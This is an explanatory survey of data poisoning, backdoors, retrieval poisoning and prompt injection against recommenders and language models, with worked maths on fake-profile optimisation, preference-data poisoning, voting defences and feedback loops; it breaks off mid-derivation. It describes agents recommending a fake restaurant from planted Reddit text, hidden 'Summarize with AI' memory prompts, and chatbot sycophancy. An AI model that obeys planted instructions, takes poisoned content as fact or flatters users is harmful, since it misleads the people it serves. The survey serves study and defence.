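# Data poisoning, backdoors and biased feedback in recommender systems and generative AI

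## How recommenders and generative models learn from strangers, and how they are attacked

Data poisoning means adding or altering records that an AI system learns from, so that it later behaves as the attacker wants. It is one of several ways to steer software whose behaviour depends on what outsiders write, rate and click. The main targets are recommender systems, which use records of what people rated, clicked, bought or wrote to rank items for a person, and generative models such as chatbots. In one test, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, added an advertising sentence to a private copy of a Reddit search result about food in Austin, Texas. An AI research agent that read the altered text recommended Sol Azteca, a Mexican restaurant that does not exist, and cited the Reddit thread as its source.

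### How a recommender learns

A recommender starts from a table. Each row is a person, each column is an item (a film, a hotel, a video), and each cell records what that person did with that item, such as rating, clicking or buying it. Nearly all the cells are empty, because nobody has tried more than a small fraction of the catalogue. The software estimates the missing values and puts the items with the highest estimates at the top of the person's page.

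The traditional method, collaborative filtering, uses other people's behaviour to make recommendations and needs no information about the items themselves. If the people who liked the same ten films as Anna also liked an eleventh, Anna will probably like it too. Modern versions use embeddings, which are short lists of numbers, one for each person and one for each item. Training starts with arbitrary numbers and adjusts them until combining a person's list with an item's list reproduces the recorded behaviour as closely as possible. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems*, describe this as minimising a loss, a measure of how far the system's estimates are from the records.

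Suppose Anna's list is (0.9, 0.1). A film with the list (0.8, 0.2) scores 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74 for her. A film with the list (0.1, 0.9) scores 0.18, so it appears far down the page.

A recommender learns each film's numbers from the records, so anyone who can add records has some influence over those numbers. An attacker can open accounts with made-up ratings or clicks, called fake profiles, to change what the recommender suggests. Injecting many fake profiles is called shilling. In a bandwagon attack, a few hundred fake profiles might all praise some well-known films and one obscure film. Training then pulls the obscure film's numbers towards those of the well-known films, and the recommender starts showing it to real fans of those films.

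Sellers, like account holders, can feed data to a recommender from outside, because they write their items' titles and descriptions and supply the pictures. This matters more now that many recommenders process text. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) describe two designs in *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models*. In one, a large language model (the kind of program behind chatbots) receives a person's history as text or coded tokens and generates the recommendations itself. In the other, the language model supports an ordinary recommender, for example by turning item descriptions into embeddings. ByteDance, Kuaishou and Amazon already run recommenders built with language models. A seller can try to change the rankings in such a system by rewording a description, without creating fake accounts.

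### How a language model learns, and what it looks up later

A language model generates text by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word. Outsiders' text can reach it at five points, three during training and two afterwards.

In pretraining, the first stage, the model is trained on a very large body of text, adjusting its internal numbers to predict each next token better. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters would need about 11 trillion tokens for efficient training. No company can write or check that much text, so developers collect it from the web, and any published web page may end up in the training data. Some public datasets are only lists of web addresses. An attacker may be able to buy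 some of the domains on such a list and change what the next developer downloads.

Developers then fine-tune the model on a much smaller set of good example answers. Company staff and contractors write many of these, but developers also gather examples from large numbers of participants, any of whom could slip in bad ones. Many firms start from a model that somebody else trained, so they inherit whatever its maker put into it.

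The next stage is training on preferences. People mark which of two or more answers to the same question they like best. A second model, the reward model, learns from these choices to score answers, and the language model is then trained to produce answers that score well. The outsiders here are the hired raters and, where a company trains on thumbs up and thumbs down, every user who can give them. A skew in the comparisons also affects answers that no person has seen, because the reward model scores those too.

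Once training ends, the model's internal numbers stay fixed, but many assistants look things up before they answer. In the simplest form, retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a store of documents for passages close in meaning to the question and pastes them into the model's input. Deep-research agents split a question into many web searches and write a report with citations from the results. A firm's internal document store usually has few outside writers, so Zhang and colleagues think it is often unrealistic to assume that an attacker can write to one. But much of what agents find on the open web is user-generated content, on pages such as forums, reviews and wikis that ordinary account holders can write on. In 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*, Zhang said that language models give a random Reddit comment almost the same weight as an article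 on a government website.

Some assistants also keep a memory of saved notes that carries over between conversations, which only the user is supposed to shape. Microsoft (2026) found companies hiding instructions in the "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages. Clicking such a button opens the assistant with a request to store the company as a trusted or preferred source. Microsoft counted more than 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies in 14 industries, but the count does not show how often they worked. According to Help Net Security's *That “summarize with AI” button might be manipulating you*, a stored entry can affect answers in later conversations on unrelated subjects.

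A change lasts much longer at some of the five points than at others. A false forum comment can reach an agent's answer at the next search, and it loses its effect when a moderator deletes it. A false record in pretraining data has no effect until somebody trains a model on it, and deleting the original page afterward does not change the model.

### The families of attack

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the type of system, the stage at which the attack acts, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The families of attack differ mainly in their stage and the capabilities they require.

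An adversarial example is an input, such as a product photo or an email, that an attacker has slightly altered so that a trained model misjudges it. The attacker needs control over that input but no access to training. NIST calls this evasion. Researchers often compute the alteration mathematically, but attackers in the field often use simpler methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study in which researchers reviewed 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain. They found 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made mostly by cropping, masking or blurring images.

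Data poisoning acts earlier, by adding or changing the records from which a model learns. Indiscriminate poisoning aims to make the model worse for everybody. Targeted poisoning changes its behaviour on only a few chosen cases, so a routine accuracy check will probably miss it. The oldest known attack of this sort, from 2006, corrupted software that generated signatures for computer worms. Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning difficult in the real world because it requires some control over training, and they list only a handful of documented cases. In one, attackers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's spam filter. In another, Twitter users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay bad behaviour in less than a day. Both systems kept updating on incoming data. Many recommenders do the same, which makes them a more natural target than a language model whose developer trains it once and then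 freezes it.

A backdoor is behaviour trained into a model that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. The trigger can be a word, a phrase, an item or a visual pattern. In the 2017 attack that opened this line of research, researchers added a small patch to some training images and changed those images' labels, and the classifier learned to put anything with the patch into the attacker's category. NIST describes backdoors as the only attacks that require control over both the training data and the later input. This is true when an attacker has to wear particular sunglasses in front of a camera. The requirement seems less strict for a chatbot or a recommender, where the trigger could be a brand name that ordinary users type anyway.

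In retrieval poisoning, the attacker plants text where a model will look it up when answering, as in the Sol Azteca case. The attack doesn't alter the model's training and requires only write access to a page that the system is likely to find.

Prompt injection works because language models receive instructions and data in one stream, with nothing that reliably separates them, so a model may follow a passage of data as if it were an instruction. In direct prompt injection, the user types the injected instruction, while in indirect prompt injection, a third party hides it in a web page, document or email, and the user is often the victim. The saved-memory prompts that Microsoft found count as prompt injection because they are commands to the assistant.

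The NIST taxonomy classes the poisoning of a model's document store as indirect prompt injection. The two could arguably be kept separate, because prompt injection gives the model a command, while a poisoned document may contain only a false claim. Vassilev and colleagues list filtering instructions out of third-party text as one defence, but such a filter could well miss a fake restaurant tip. Moderators face the same difficulty, as Zhang told 404 Media that wording alone hardly distinguishes a poisoned comment from a real diner's praise.

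Recommender researchers use some different terms from NIST's. Wang, Yu and colleagues use "system degradation" or "untargeted attack" for what NIST calls an availability attack. Their "targeted manipulation", which aims to promote or demote particular items, is close to NIST's "integrity violation". The word "targeted" causes the most confusion. In NIST's usage, targeted poisoning changes a model's output on a small number of chosen inputs, whereas a recommender attack counts as targeted if it pushes a chosen item, even to every user of the service. The NIST index of attacks has no entry for recommenders, so the two vocabularies have developed largely in parallel. Surveys of deep learning classify attacks in a third way. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lists backdoors alongside untargeted and targeted attacks as attackers' goals, although a backdoor is as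 much a technique as a goal.

### What an attacker knows and can afford

Vendors usually want to promote or demote particular items. Wang, Yu and colleagues suspect that the platform's competitors are behind many attempts to degrade a whole system. Both kinds of attacker have limited knowledge and resources, and must avoid detection.

The literature classifies attacks by how much the attacker knows. White-box attackers know the model and its training data in full, while black-box attackers know little or nothing and can at most submit inputs and observe the results. Gray-box attacks lie in between. White-box studies are useful as a worst case, but an ordinary attacker, such as a shopkeeper with a grudge, knows far less. Attackers without full knowledge usually train a substitute model, design the attack against it and hope that it also works on the real one.

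Laboratory results are easiest to misread when judging how much effort an attack would take. Many papers report a poisoning rate, the attacker's share of all accounts or training records. In a test dataset with 10,000 accounts, a rate of 1% means 100 fake profiles, which one person could manage. On a service with 100 million accounts, the same rate means a million fake profiles. It therefore matters a great deal how far an attack depends on the share and how far on the absolute number, and this may differ between recommenders and language models.

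Attackers can build fake profiles from a fixed template with little effort, but defenders learn to recognize the template. Profiles that imitate real people take more work but go undetected for longer.

Studies often measure the success of an attack on a recommender by the hit ratio (HR@K), the share of real users who get the target item among their top K recommendations. An HR@10 of 0.05 means that one real user in twenty has the item in the top ten. For generative models, studies often use the attack success rate, the share of trials in which the attacker's chosen output appears.

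### Skew without an attacker

Much misleading data comes from people who mean no harm. Wang, Cui and colleagues treat resistance to attack and resistance to noise as separate properties of a recommender. Under noise they list accidental clicks, clickbait and position bias, the tendency to click whatever is at the top. Position bias is closely related to exposure bias, the distortion that arises because people can react only to what they were shown. When a system treats clicks on its own top results as proof of what people like and ranks by those clicks, it creates a feedback loop in which its outputs shape the data it next learns from. Chatbots have a similar problem called sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter users even when this makes the answer less accurate. Training can strengthen sycophancy if raters prefer answers that agree with them.

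Harm can look just like the result of an attack even when nobody intended one. Google's AI Overviews once recommended adding glue to pizza sauce after its search turned up an 11-year-old joke on Reddit. The joke reached the answer by the same route as the Sol Azteca advertisement, but it was written before AI Overviews existed, so its author was almost certainly not trying to manipulate the product.

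Training data can also degrade without anyone intending harm. *The Impact of LLM-Generated Reviews on Recommender Systems* (2026) compared hotel recommenders trained on human reviews with others trained on AI-generated ones. The AI-generated reviews were more alike, with a smaller vocabulary and a narrower emotional range. Recommenders trained on them performed worse on both human and AI-generated text, while those trained on human reviews performed well on both. A platform could cause this problem by offering customers AI help with writing reviews.

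Vassilev and colleagues leave flaws that arise without an attacker out of their taxonomy, which covers only adversarial use. That is reasonable for a security document, but the distinction matters in practice because the remedies differ. Detecting fake accounts does not correct the bias that results when thousands of real people click the top result out of habit.

### Kinds of evidence

The main dispute in this field is whether attacks that work in theory and in the laboratory also work on deployed systems. This is hard to settle, largely because researchers often should not run the most informative experiment. Zhang and colleagues could swap text inside open-source agents, but OpenAI's and Google's agents search on company servers, so fully testing them would have meant publishing false content on the live web. The researchers judged that unethical.

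Reports from the field have the opposite weakness, because moderators can see spam but not how many chatbot answers it changed. 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* reports that the moderators of r/biohackers, a Reddit forum about supplements and self-experimentation, banned new posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy. The moderators said sellers were spamming the forum so that chatbots would pick up the posts. The OECD's *AI-Driven Spam Campaigns Manipulate Reddit to Influence Chatbot Outputs* (2026) lists the same case in a public incident database. That entry is an AI-generated summary of press coverage and is marked as not representing the OECD's official views, so it adds no independent confirmation.

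| Kind of evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | How far a given amount of false data can move a model under stated assumptions | Whether a real service meets those assumptions |
| Simulation (recorded ratings, copied web pages) | Cause and effect, since researchers can run the same system with and without the false data | How a live service's filters, moderators and users would react |
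| Training experiment | Whether poisoned or skewed records change a model that researchers train themselves | Whether the effect survives a company's own data, scale and later training |
| Field test on a live service | Whether a manipulation gets past the defences in place at the time | Why it worked inside a closed system, or what a large campaign would do |
| Incident report | That people attempt manipulation, and by what route | How often they succeed, or how many attempts nobody noticed |

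## Theory: how far a few false records can move a model

Suppose a hotel has 20 honest ratings that average 3.0, and five fake accounts each give it a 5. The total rises from 60 to 85 across 25 ratings, so the average rises to 3.4. Adding f false 5s to h honest ratings that average a raises the average by f(5 − a)/(h + f). Going from 3.0 to 3.4 therefore takes one false rating for every four honest ones. For a hotel with 2,000 honest ratings, the same increase would take 500 fake accounts.

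Personalised predictions can be much easier to move. A nearest-neighbour recommender predicts a user's rating from the ratings of people whose past ratings are most like that user's. Suppose it uses ten neighbours, who give the hotel 2.5 on average. If fake accounts that rate it 5 replace four of them and the other six still average 2.5, the prediction rises to (6 × 2.5 + 4 × 5)/10 = 3.5.

Four fake accounts moved the prediction by one point, while five moved the plain average by 0.4. Because the neighbourhood has a fixed size, the four fakes make up 40% of it whether the hotel has 20 ratings or 2,000. The same fakes can be neighbours of many users at once, but the attacker's difficulty is getting them into those neighbourhoods.

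### Neighbours and rarely rated items

Lam and Riedl (2004), in *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, studied a version of this method that the film site MovieLens had used for several years. It predicts user u's rating of item i as

p(u,i) = r̄(u) + Σ w(u,v) × [r(v,i) − r̄(v)] / Σ |w(u,v)|

Here r̄(u) is the user's average rating, r(v,i) is neighbour v's rating of the item, r̄(v) is that neighbour's average, and w(u,v) is the correlation between the user's and the neighbour's past ratings. The sums run over the 20 most similar people who have rated the item. The software discounts similarity between people with few ratings in common, so Lam and Riedl had their fake accounts rate every film in the catalogue. In the stronger of their two attacks, the fake accounts rated each film close to its public average, which made them resemble many real people.

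Only people who have rated an item can be neighbours for it, which leaves rarely rated items exposed. If 15 real people have rated a film, at least five of the 20 neighbour places are empty, and any fake account that is similar enough can take one. In simulations on about a million MovieLens ratings, the less popular a film was, the more the attack increased its appearances in users' top 40. But popularity made little difference to how far the predicted rating moved. This may be because only extreme predictions reach the top 40, and a prediction becomes extreme only when nearly all the neighbours agree.

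Lam and Riedl found that using 500 neighbours instead of 20 made very little difference, though the larger neighbourhood was slightly easier to attack overall. This makes sense for obscure films, because a larger neighbourhood has room for more fakes but there are no more honest raters to dilute them.

Switching to an item-based method, which predicts from the user's own ratings of similar items, improved resistance much more. An attacker cannot change those ratings, only which items count as similar. The prediction is a weighted average of the user's ratings, so it cannot exceed the highest of them. With 100 fake accounts, the strongest attack raised predictions by 1.3 points under the user-based method and by 0.47 under the item-based one. Popularity no longer predicted which films gained most in the recommendations.

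In *Revisiting Adversarially Learned Injection Attacks Against Recommender Systems*, Tang, Wen and Wang (2020) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion, that unpopular items are harder to promote. They worked mostly with recommenders that use embeddings, and tested them on check-ins from Gowalla, a location-sharing service. In one such recommender, the attack raised the share of users with at least one of five target venues in their top 50 from 10.1% to 14.1% for popular venues, and from 0.05% to 1.8% for rarely visited ones. The increase was larger in percentage points for popular venues, even though the share for rare venues grew more than thirtyfold. Rare items may be easy to move up the rankings but hard to move into many users' top 50, because they start so far from most users' tastes.

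### Poisoning as an optimisation problem

Early attacks, such as the bandwagon attack, filled in fake profiles by fixed rules. *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Robust Recommendation* (2024) describes a later shift towards computing the most effective profiles. In simplified notation, the problem that Tang and colleagues set out is:

Choose F to minimise A(θ\*), where θ\* is the θ that minimises T(H, θ) + T(F, θ).

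- H is the table of honest records.
- F is the table of false records, the only thing the attacker controls.
- θ stands for all the numbers that the recommender learns, such as its embeddings.
- T is the training loss on a set of records.
- θ\* is the set of learned numbers after training on honest and false records together.
- A is the attacker's loss, which is small when the trained model does what the attacker wants.

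The problem has two levels, with one minimisation inside another. At the inner level, the platform trains its model on whatever data it has. At the outer level, the attacker picks the data, anticipating how the platform will train on it. Wang, Yu and colleagues equivalently write the outer level as a maximisation of the attacker's success, and they use the same form for attacks that degrade a whole system.

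To promote an item k, Tang and colleagues use

A = −Σ log [exp(r(u,k)) / Σ exp(r(u,i))]

where r(u,i) is the trained model's score for real user u and item i. The outer sum runs over all real users and the inner one over all items. If item k far outscores everything else for some user, the fraction is close to 1, its logarithm is close to 0, and that user adds almost nothing to the attacker's loss.

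*Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems* (Fang, Gong and Liu, 2020) also limits the attacker to at most m fake accounts. Each account gives whole-number scores to the target and up to n other items, called filler items. The limit on filler items matters because an account that rates the entire catalogue, as Lam and Riedl's did, is easy to spot.

This problem is too large to solve by trying every option. In the Gowalla test, 131 fake accounts could each visit or not visit any of about 14,000 venues, which gives roughly 2 to the power of 1.8 million possible tables. Scoring one table properly means retraining the recommender. Fang and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard in general, meaning no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. To make it manageable, they allow fractional ratings such as 3.7 during the calculation and round them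 at the end. They also design one fake account at a time instead of all m together.

### Approximate solutions

An attacker who can't see a platform's model can experiment offline on a substitute, called a surrogate. In *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems*, Huang, Mu and colleagues (2021) trained a surrogate to behave like an already compromised recommender. They used its predictions of what a fake account would rate to help choose that account's filler items.

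An attack designed on a surrogate may fail on the real model if the two work differently. Tang and colleagues found that most of their attacks were much less effective against an item-based nearest-neighbour recommender, which has no embeddings. But one attack, designed on a simple embedding model, transferred well to every recommender they tried.

Given a surrogate, the attacker can improve the false records step by step using gradients. A gradient shows how much the attacker's loss would change if each entry in F changed slightly. By the chain rule of calculus, it has two parts:

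dA/dF = ∂A/∂F + (∂A/∂θ\*) × (∂θ\*/∂F)

The term ∂A/∂F covers any direct effect of the false records on the predictions. The product covers their effect through training, where false records change the learned numbers, which then change the predictions. Tang and colleagues found that four earlier studies, including one by Fang and colleagues, had left out the product. Leaving it out amounts to assuming that false data do not affect the trained model, even though the purpose of poisoning is to change that model. In many embedding models ∂A/∂F is zero, so the product is the entire gradient.

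Calculating the full gradient takes a lot of memory and computation, because the attacker must store the surrogate's state at every training step and work backwards through all of them. Tang and colleagues tried working back through only the last few steps. On an artificial dataset with 900 real users, 100 fake ones and 300 items, tracing 5% of the steps put the target in the top ten recommendations for about 37% of real users, compared with 57% for the full calculation. One account in ten was fake in that test, so the result is better evidence about the method than about a realistic campaign.

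With a neural-network surrogate, the full gradient gave a slightly weaker attack than a partial one, perhaps because a little noise helps the search escape poor solutions. On the Gowalla data, tracing more steps through that surrogate mostly did not improve the attack on other models. Earlier studies probably underestimated the worst case, but how much the full gradient strengthens the attack depends on the surrogate.

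Influence functions avoid retraining altogether. They estimate how a prediction would change if one record disappeared from the training data:

change in prediction ≈ (1/E) × ∇r̂ × C⁻¹ × ∇ℓ

E is the number of training records. ∇ℓ describes how strongly the record affects each model parameter, and ∇r̂ describes how the prediction responds to changes in each parameter. C is a matrix of second derivatives that measures how tightly the rest of the data constrains the parameters. If little other data bears on an item, a single record can change its prediction substantially.

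The same method can estimate the effect of adding a record. The estimate is good for a small change but gets worse as the share of false records grows. In the hotel example, the method estimates that each false 5 raises the average by (5 − 3)/20 = 0.1, so five of them should raise it to 3.5. The actual average is 3.4, because each added rating also reduces the weight of the others.

Fang and colleagues use influence functions to decide which real users to aim at. They estimate how much removing each user's ratings would change the predictions for the target item. They then design the fake profiles to get the item recommended to the users with the most influence and ignore the rest.

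### Guarantees from voting

A defence that stops every known attack may still fail against a new one. In *PORE*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2023) therefore looked for a limit on what any attack could do with a given number of fake accounts. Their system draws a random sample of users, trains a small recommender on that sample, and repeats this many times. Each small recommender picks items for the users in its sample, and a user's final list contains the items picked most often.

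A fake account can affect only the samples that contain it. The smaller of the two main test datasets has 943 real users, and the standard sample size there is 200 users. One fake account leaves about 79% of samples clean, while ten leave about 9%. In the worst case, the attacker controls the votes from every contaminated sample, so an item is safe if its lead is too large for those votes to overturn.

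Jia and colleagues call a system (e, r)-provably robust for a user if at least r of the N items it would normally recommend stay on the list when an attacker adds up to e fake accounts, whatever ratings those accounts give. The same calculation, applied to items the user is known to like, gives a minimum accuracy under attack.

The guarantees are modest. With samples of 200 users and a list of ten recommendations, the formula guarantees nothing to any user of the smaller dataset once there are 11 fake accounts, about 1.2% of the number of real users. Smaller samples are more likely to avoid the fakes. With samples of 50, about 58% would contain none of ten fake accounts. But a recommender trained on 50 people has less to learn from, so shrinking the samples to gain robustness eventually reduces accuracy.

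Voting reduced accuracy little, if at all, at the sample sizes that Jia and colleagues compared. They measured precision, the share of the ten recommended films that appeared among ratings held back from training. For an item-based recommender, voting changed precision from 33.1% to 33.3% on the smaller dataset and from 27.0% to 26.3% on the larger one. With another algorithm, voting improved precision on both. These comparisons used samples of 300 and 1,000 users, while most of the guarantees used 200 and 500, but the researchers report similar accuracy at other sizes. The larger drawback is the amount of computation, since the standard setting trains 100,000 small recommenders.

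The guarantee covers attempts to ruin recommendations in general, but Jia and colleagues leave attacks that promote a chosen item to future work. This gap is serious for a shop or a video site, because even if the system guarantees that six of a user's ten recommendations will survive, a dishonest seller needs only one of the other four places. The calculation also assumes that the original data is clean, which may not be true for a platform that has already been attacked.

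The bound is too pessimistic in one respect, because it assumes that attackers know everything about the system and that each fake account can rate every item. Jia and colleagues expect that limiting the number of ratings per account would give stronger guarantees.

### How many false preferences it takes

Similar questions arise for language models trained on people's choices between answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses a reward model, with a penalty that discourages the language model from moving far from a reference model, often the version from before this stage. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) adjusts the language model without a reward model. It makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, again compared with a reference model.

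Both methods usually assume that the probability of preferring answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + exp(−d)), where d is A's reward minus B's. The probability is 50% if the rewards are equal and 73% if A's is higher by 1. A false preference pair shifts the estimate of d in the attacker's direction.

In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) calculated how many false pairs an attacker must add to impose a chosen policy. A policy is a model's probability of giving each possible answer to each prompt. The attack succeeds if the trained policy is within a small, fixed distance of the attacker's target.

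For RLHF on single answers, they prove that the following number of false pairs is enough, rounded up:

(λw² + 2nw)/0.278

Here n is the number of honest pairs, λ is the strength of the penalty that keeps the reward model's weights small, and w is the size of the weights that would make the attacker's policy the best one. The constant 0.278 comes from the shape of the preference formula. If λ and w are both 1, four false pairs are enough when there is no honest data. With 10,000 honest pairs, the same calculation gives about 72,000 false pairs.

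The second figure, 72,000 pairs, is an upper bound on the number an attacker needs, so a cleverer attack might need far fewer. The attack in the proof repeats a single comparison, so a filter for duplicates could catch it unless the attacker varied the wording.

For DPO, Nika and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the number of pairs an attacker needs to succeed. The bound is a term that grows with the square of the distance between the target's parameters and the reference model's, minus the number of honest pairs. With λ = 1, a distance of 10 and a negligible error tolerance, the attacker needs at least 360 pairs if there is no honest data. With 1,000 honest pairs the bound becomes −640, which is no use to a defender. The subtraction in effect allows for the possibility that every honest pair already helps the attacker.

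Nika and colleagues conclude that DPO becomes more resistant relative to RLHF as the attacker's target moves further from the reference model. Their comparison uses the same lower bound, so it too becomes uninformative when honest data is plentiful and the target is too close to the reference model.

The proofs assume that rewards are a weighted sum of fixed features and that policies have a similarly simple form. Large language models do not fit this, and Nika and colleagues say it is unclear whether the attacks are feasible for more general models. They also assume an attacker who knows the whole training set-up and can write an answer that differs from another in any desired way. Real attackers often have a narrower goal than imposing a whole policy, such as getting a model to praise one product, and these bounds give little idea of how few pairs that would take.

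### From the formulas to real platforms

Researchers disagree about how much of a platform's data an attacker could realistically see. *Spattack* (2025), a study of recommenders whose training data stays on users' devices, calls full access to past interactions often unrealistic. Tang and colleagues consider full access a reasonable worst-case assumption, because Amazon reviews, Twitter follows and Quora upvotes were all public, but add that real systems rely much more on implicit signals such as purchases and viewing, which outsiders usually cannot see. But partial knowledge may be enough. In simulations by Huang and colleagues, an attacker who knew only 30% of the ratings did nearly as well as one who knew them all.

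The usual formulation also assumes that the platform trains on everything it receives. A real service may first remove suspicious accounts or give new accounts less weight. Guarantees such as PORE's apply only up to a stated number of fake accounts. A platform cannot count the fake accounts it has failed to detect, so it has to guess the total. If the guess is too low, the platform may rely on a mathematically correct guarantee that does not apply to it.

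Finally, the formulas treat honest records as fixed. On a live service, promoting an item can start a feedback loop, because more real people see it and their clicks enter the training data as honest records. Lam and Riedl cite an earlier experiment in which people who saw manipulated predictions shifted their own ratings towards them, and warn that this could make shilling doubly harmful, since the people it misleads may influence others.

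## Theory: how skewed feedback grows when a system learns from its own effects

A feedback loop can start without an attacker. Suppose a travel site lists two equally good hotels, the Harbour at the top of the page and the Park below it. Every visitor looks at the top listing, but only one in five looks at the lower one. One in ten people who look at a listing clicks on it. For every 100 visitors, the Harbour gets 10 clicks and the Park gets 2.

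If the site ranks by clicks, the Harbour stays on top. More data doesn't help, because after 10,000 showings the Harbour still has about 1,000 clicks and the Park about 200. Even if the Park were four times as good, it would get only 8 clicks for every 10 the Harbour gets, and would still rank below it.

Position bias is one source of skewed feedback. According to *A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options* (2025), exposure bias can also arise from competition, when some items tend to appear beside popular alternatives. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) describes how such biases build up with each round of retraining. Popular items become more dominant, and user groups that the system serves badly generate less data, so their recommendations get worse.

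### Correcting clicks for the chance that anyone looked

Inverse propensity weighting divides an item's clicks by its propensity, the probability that a user looked at it. The Harbour's 10 clicks divided by 1 give 10, and the Park's 2 divided by 0.2 also give 10, so the hotels are equal again.

Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, proved that this correction works on average for whole rankings. If people look at an item with probability q, and click on it with probability c when they look, it gets an average of q × c clicks per showing. Dividing by q leaves c. Accidental clicks don't change which ranking comes out best, provided they are equally likely at every position and relevant items still attract more clicks than irrelevant ones.

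The proof requires every relevant item to have some chance of being noticed, and the site has to know the propensities, at least relative to one another. Joachims and colleagues estimated them on a live search engine for scientific articles by swapping the top result with one at a random position in the first 21 and comparing how often people clicked the same article in each position. With the top position set to 1, the lowest propensity was about 0.12.

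The correction can fail in several ways:

- **Nobody sees the item.** It has no clicks to reweight, and its propensity is zero.
- **Very few people see it.** At a propensity of 0.01, each click counts as 100, so a few stray clicks can swamp the estimate. A fake click in that position also counts as 100. The usual remedy is to set a minimum propensity, which brings back some bias in exchange for steadier estimates. In simulations by Joachims and colleagues, ignoring the bias altogether worked better than the plain correction when there was little data.
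- **The propensities are wrong.** The same simulations tolerated overestimates of small propensities, but underestimates could do harm.
- **Items never change places.** If the Harbour is always on top, the clicks fit two explanations equally well: people rarely look at the Park, or they look and don't like it. Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025), in *Unidentified and Confounded?*, studied models that estimate position effects and relevance together. They proved that such models need either items that swap positions or similar items at different positions.
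- **People click for other reasons.** Some users trust whatever the site puts first. *Reaching the End of Unbiasedness* (2022) showed that this kind of correction can be unbiased only if position scales and shifts the click probability in a straight-line way. No existing method comes with a guarantee for all plausible behaviour.

Evidence from real services is mixed. Joachims and colleagues found that the correction substantially improved results on their search engine. *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality* (Hager, Deffayet and colleagues, 2024) tested several corrections on a dataset of over 1.2 billion search sessions from the Chinese search engine Baidu. The corrections improved click predictions but did not reliably improve rankings as judged by experts. Part of this gap may arise because experts and users can disagree about what is relevant.

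### When recommendations change the person

Reweighting corrects bias in the data on what people like. It can't help if the recommendations change people's tastes, because later clicks then accurately reflect the new tastes.

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, modelled this possibility. They describe a user's interest in an item by a number μ, which is positive for liking and negative for dislike. In the simplest version, each showing changes it as follows:

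μ(next) = (1 + k) × μ + b

Here b is a constant drift and k is how strongly current interest affects its own change at each showing. With k = 0.1 and b = 0, an interest of 1 grows to 2.6 after 10 showings and 117 after 50, while a mild dislike of −1 falls to −117 after 50. If k lies between −2 and 0, interest settles at −b/k. Someone who tires of a subject with repeated exposure would have a negative k.

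Jiang and colleagues call the process degenerate if interest moves arbitrarily far from its starting point. The process is weakly degenerate if interest keeps reaching new extremes but may return in between, and strongly degenerate if interest moves away permanently. In a more general version with random steps, weak degeneracy requires only a threshold above which interest always has some chance of rising and below which it always has some chance of falling. Strong degeneracy follows if, in addition, the steps have a maximum size and the average drift at the extremes is outward and doesn't shrink to zero. These results assume that the system keeps showing the item forever.

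These conditions are mathematically mild, but whether real people meet them is an empirical question. Jiang and colleagues list as a limitation that nobody can observe interest directly. Their model also treats items and users as independent of one another.

In the simulations, five recommenders each chose 5 of 100 items to show at every step. All but the one that chose at random soon narrowed their choices to the five items that reinforced themselves most strongly. Accuracy did not protect against this, since a recommender that knew the user's current interests exactly drove those interests to extremes faster than two that had to learn them by trial. Adding a little noise to that recommender's choices sped up the process, because it then found items that reinforced themselves more strongly, but larger amounts of noise slowed the process down.

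The best remedies were continuous random exploration and a catalogue that grows at least in proportion to time, so that no single item has to appear endlessly. But the two recommenders with perfect information still produced extreme user interests at every growth rate tested.

A broader theory covers any model that developers retrain on data it has influenced. *Performative Prediction* (2020) proves that repeated retraining settles on a single stable model if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model. In the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), this means the data's sensitivity must be less than γ/L, where γ is the minimum curvature of the training loss and L limits how quickly the loss's gradient can change. Outside these conditions, retraining may never settle. In one toy case, the model alternates between 0 and 1 forever, although the best value is ½. A stable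 model may also be a poor one, like the site that always puts the Harbour on top.

### From a small majority to a large one

In chatbots, the training formula itself can magnify a small skew. Suppose that before preference training, a chatbot asked to suggest a drink suggests coffee and tea equally often. A thousand raters split evenly between the two answers. Someone then adds 50 false votes for coffee, raising its share to 550 of 1,050 votes, or 52.4%.

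The reward model turns this preference into d, coffee's reward minus tea's. With P as coffee's share of the votes, the preference formula from the previous section, known as the Bradley–Terry model, gives:

d = ln[P/(1 − P)] = ln(550/500) ≈ 0.095

RLHF then trains the language model on this reward, minus the penalty for moving away from the reference model. If π(y) is the trained model's probability of giving answer y and π_ref(y) is the reference model's, training maximises:

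Σ π(y) × r(y) − β × Σ π(y) × ln[π(y)/π_ref(y)]

The second sum, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the model has moved, and β sets the price of moving. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, the best solution is the one where shifting a little probability from one answer to another gains nothing. This means that r(y) − β × ln[π(y)/π_ref(y)] has the same value for every answer. Rearranging gives:

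π(y) is proportional to π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

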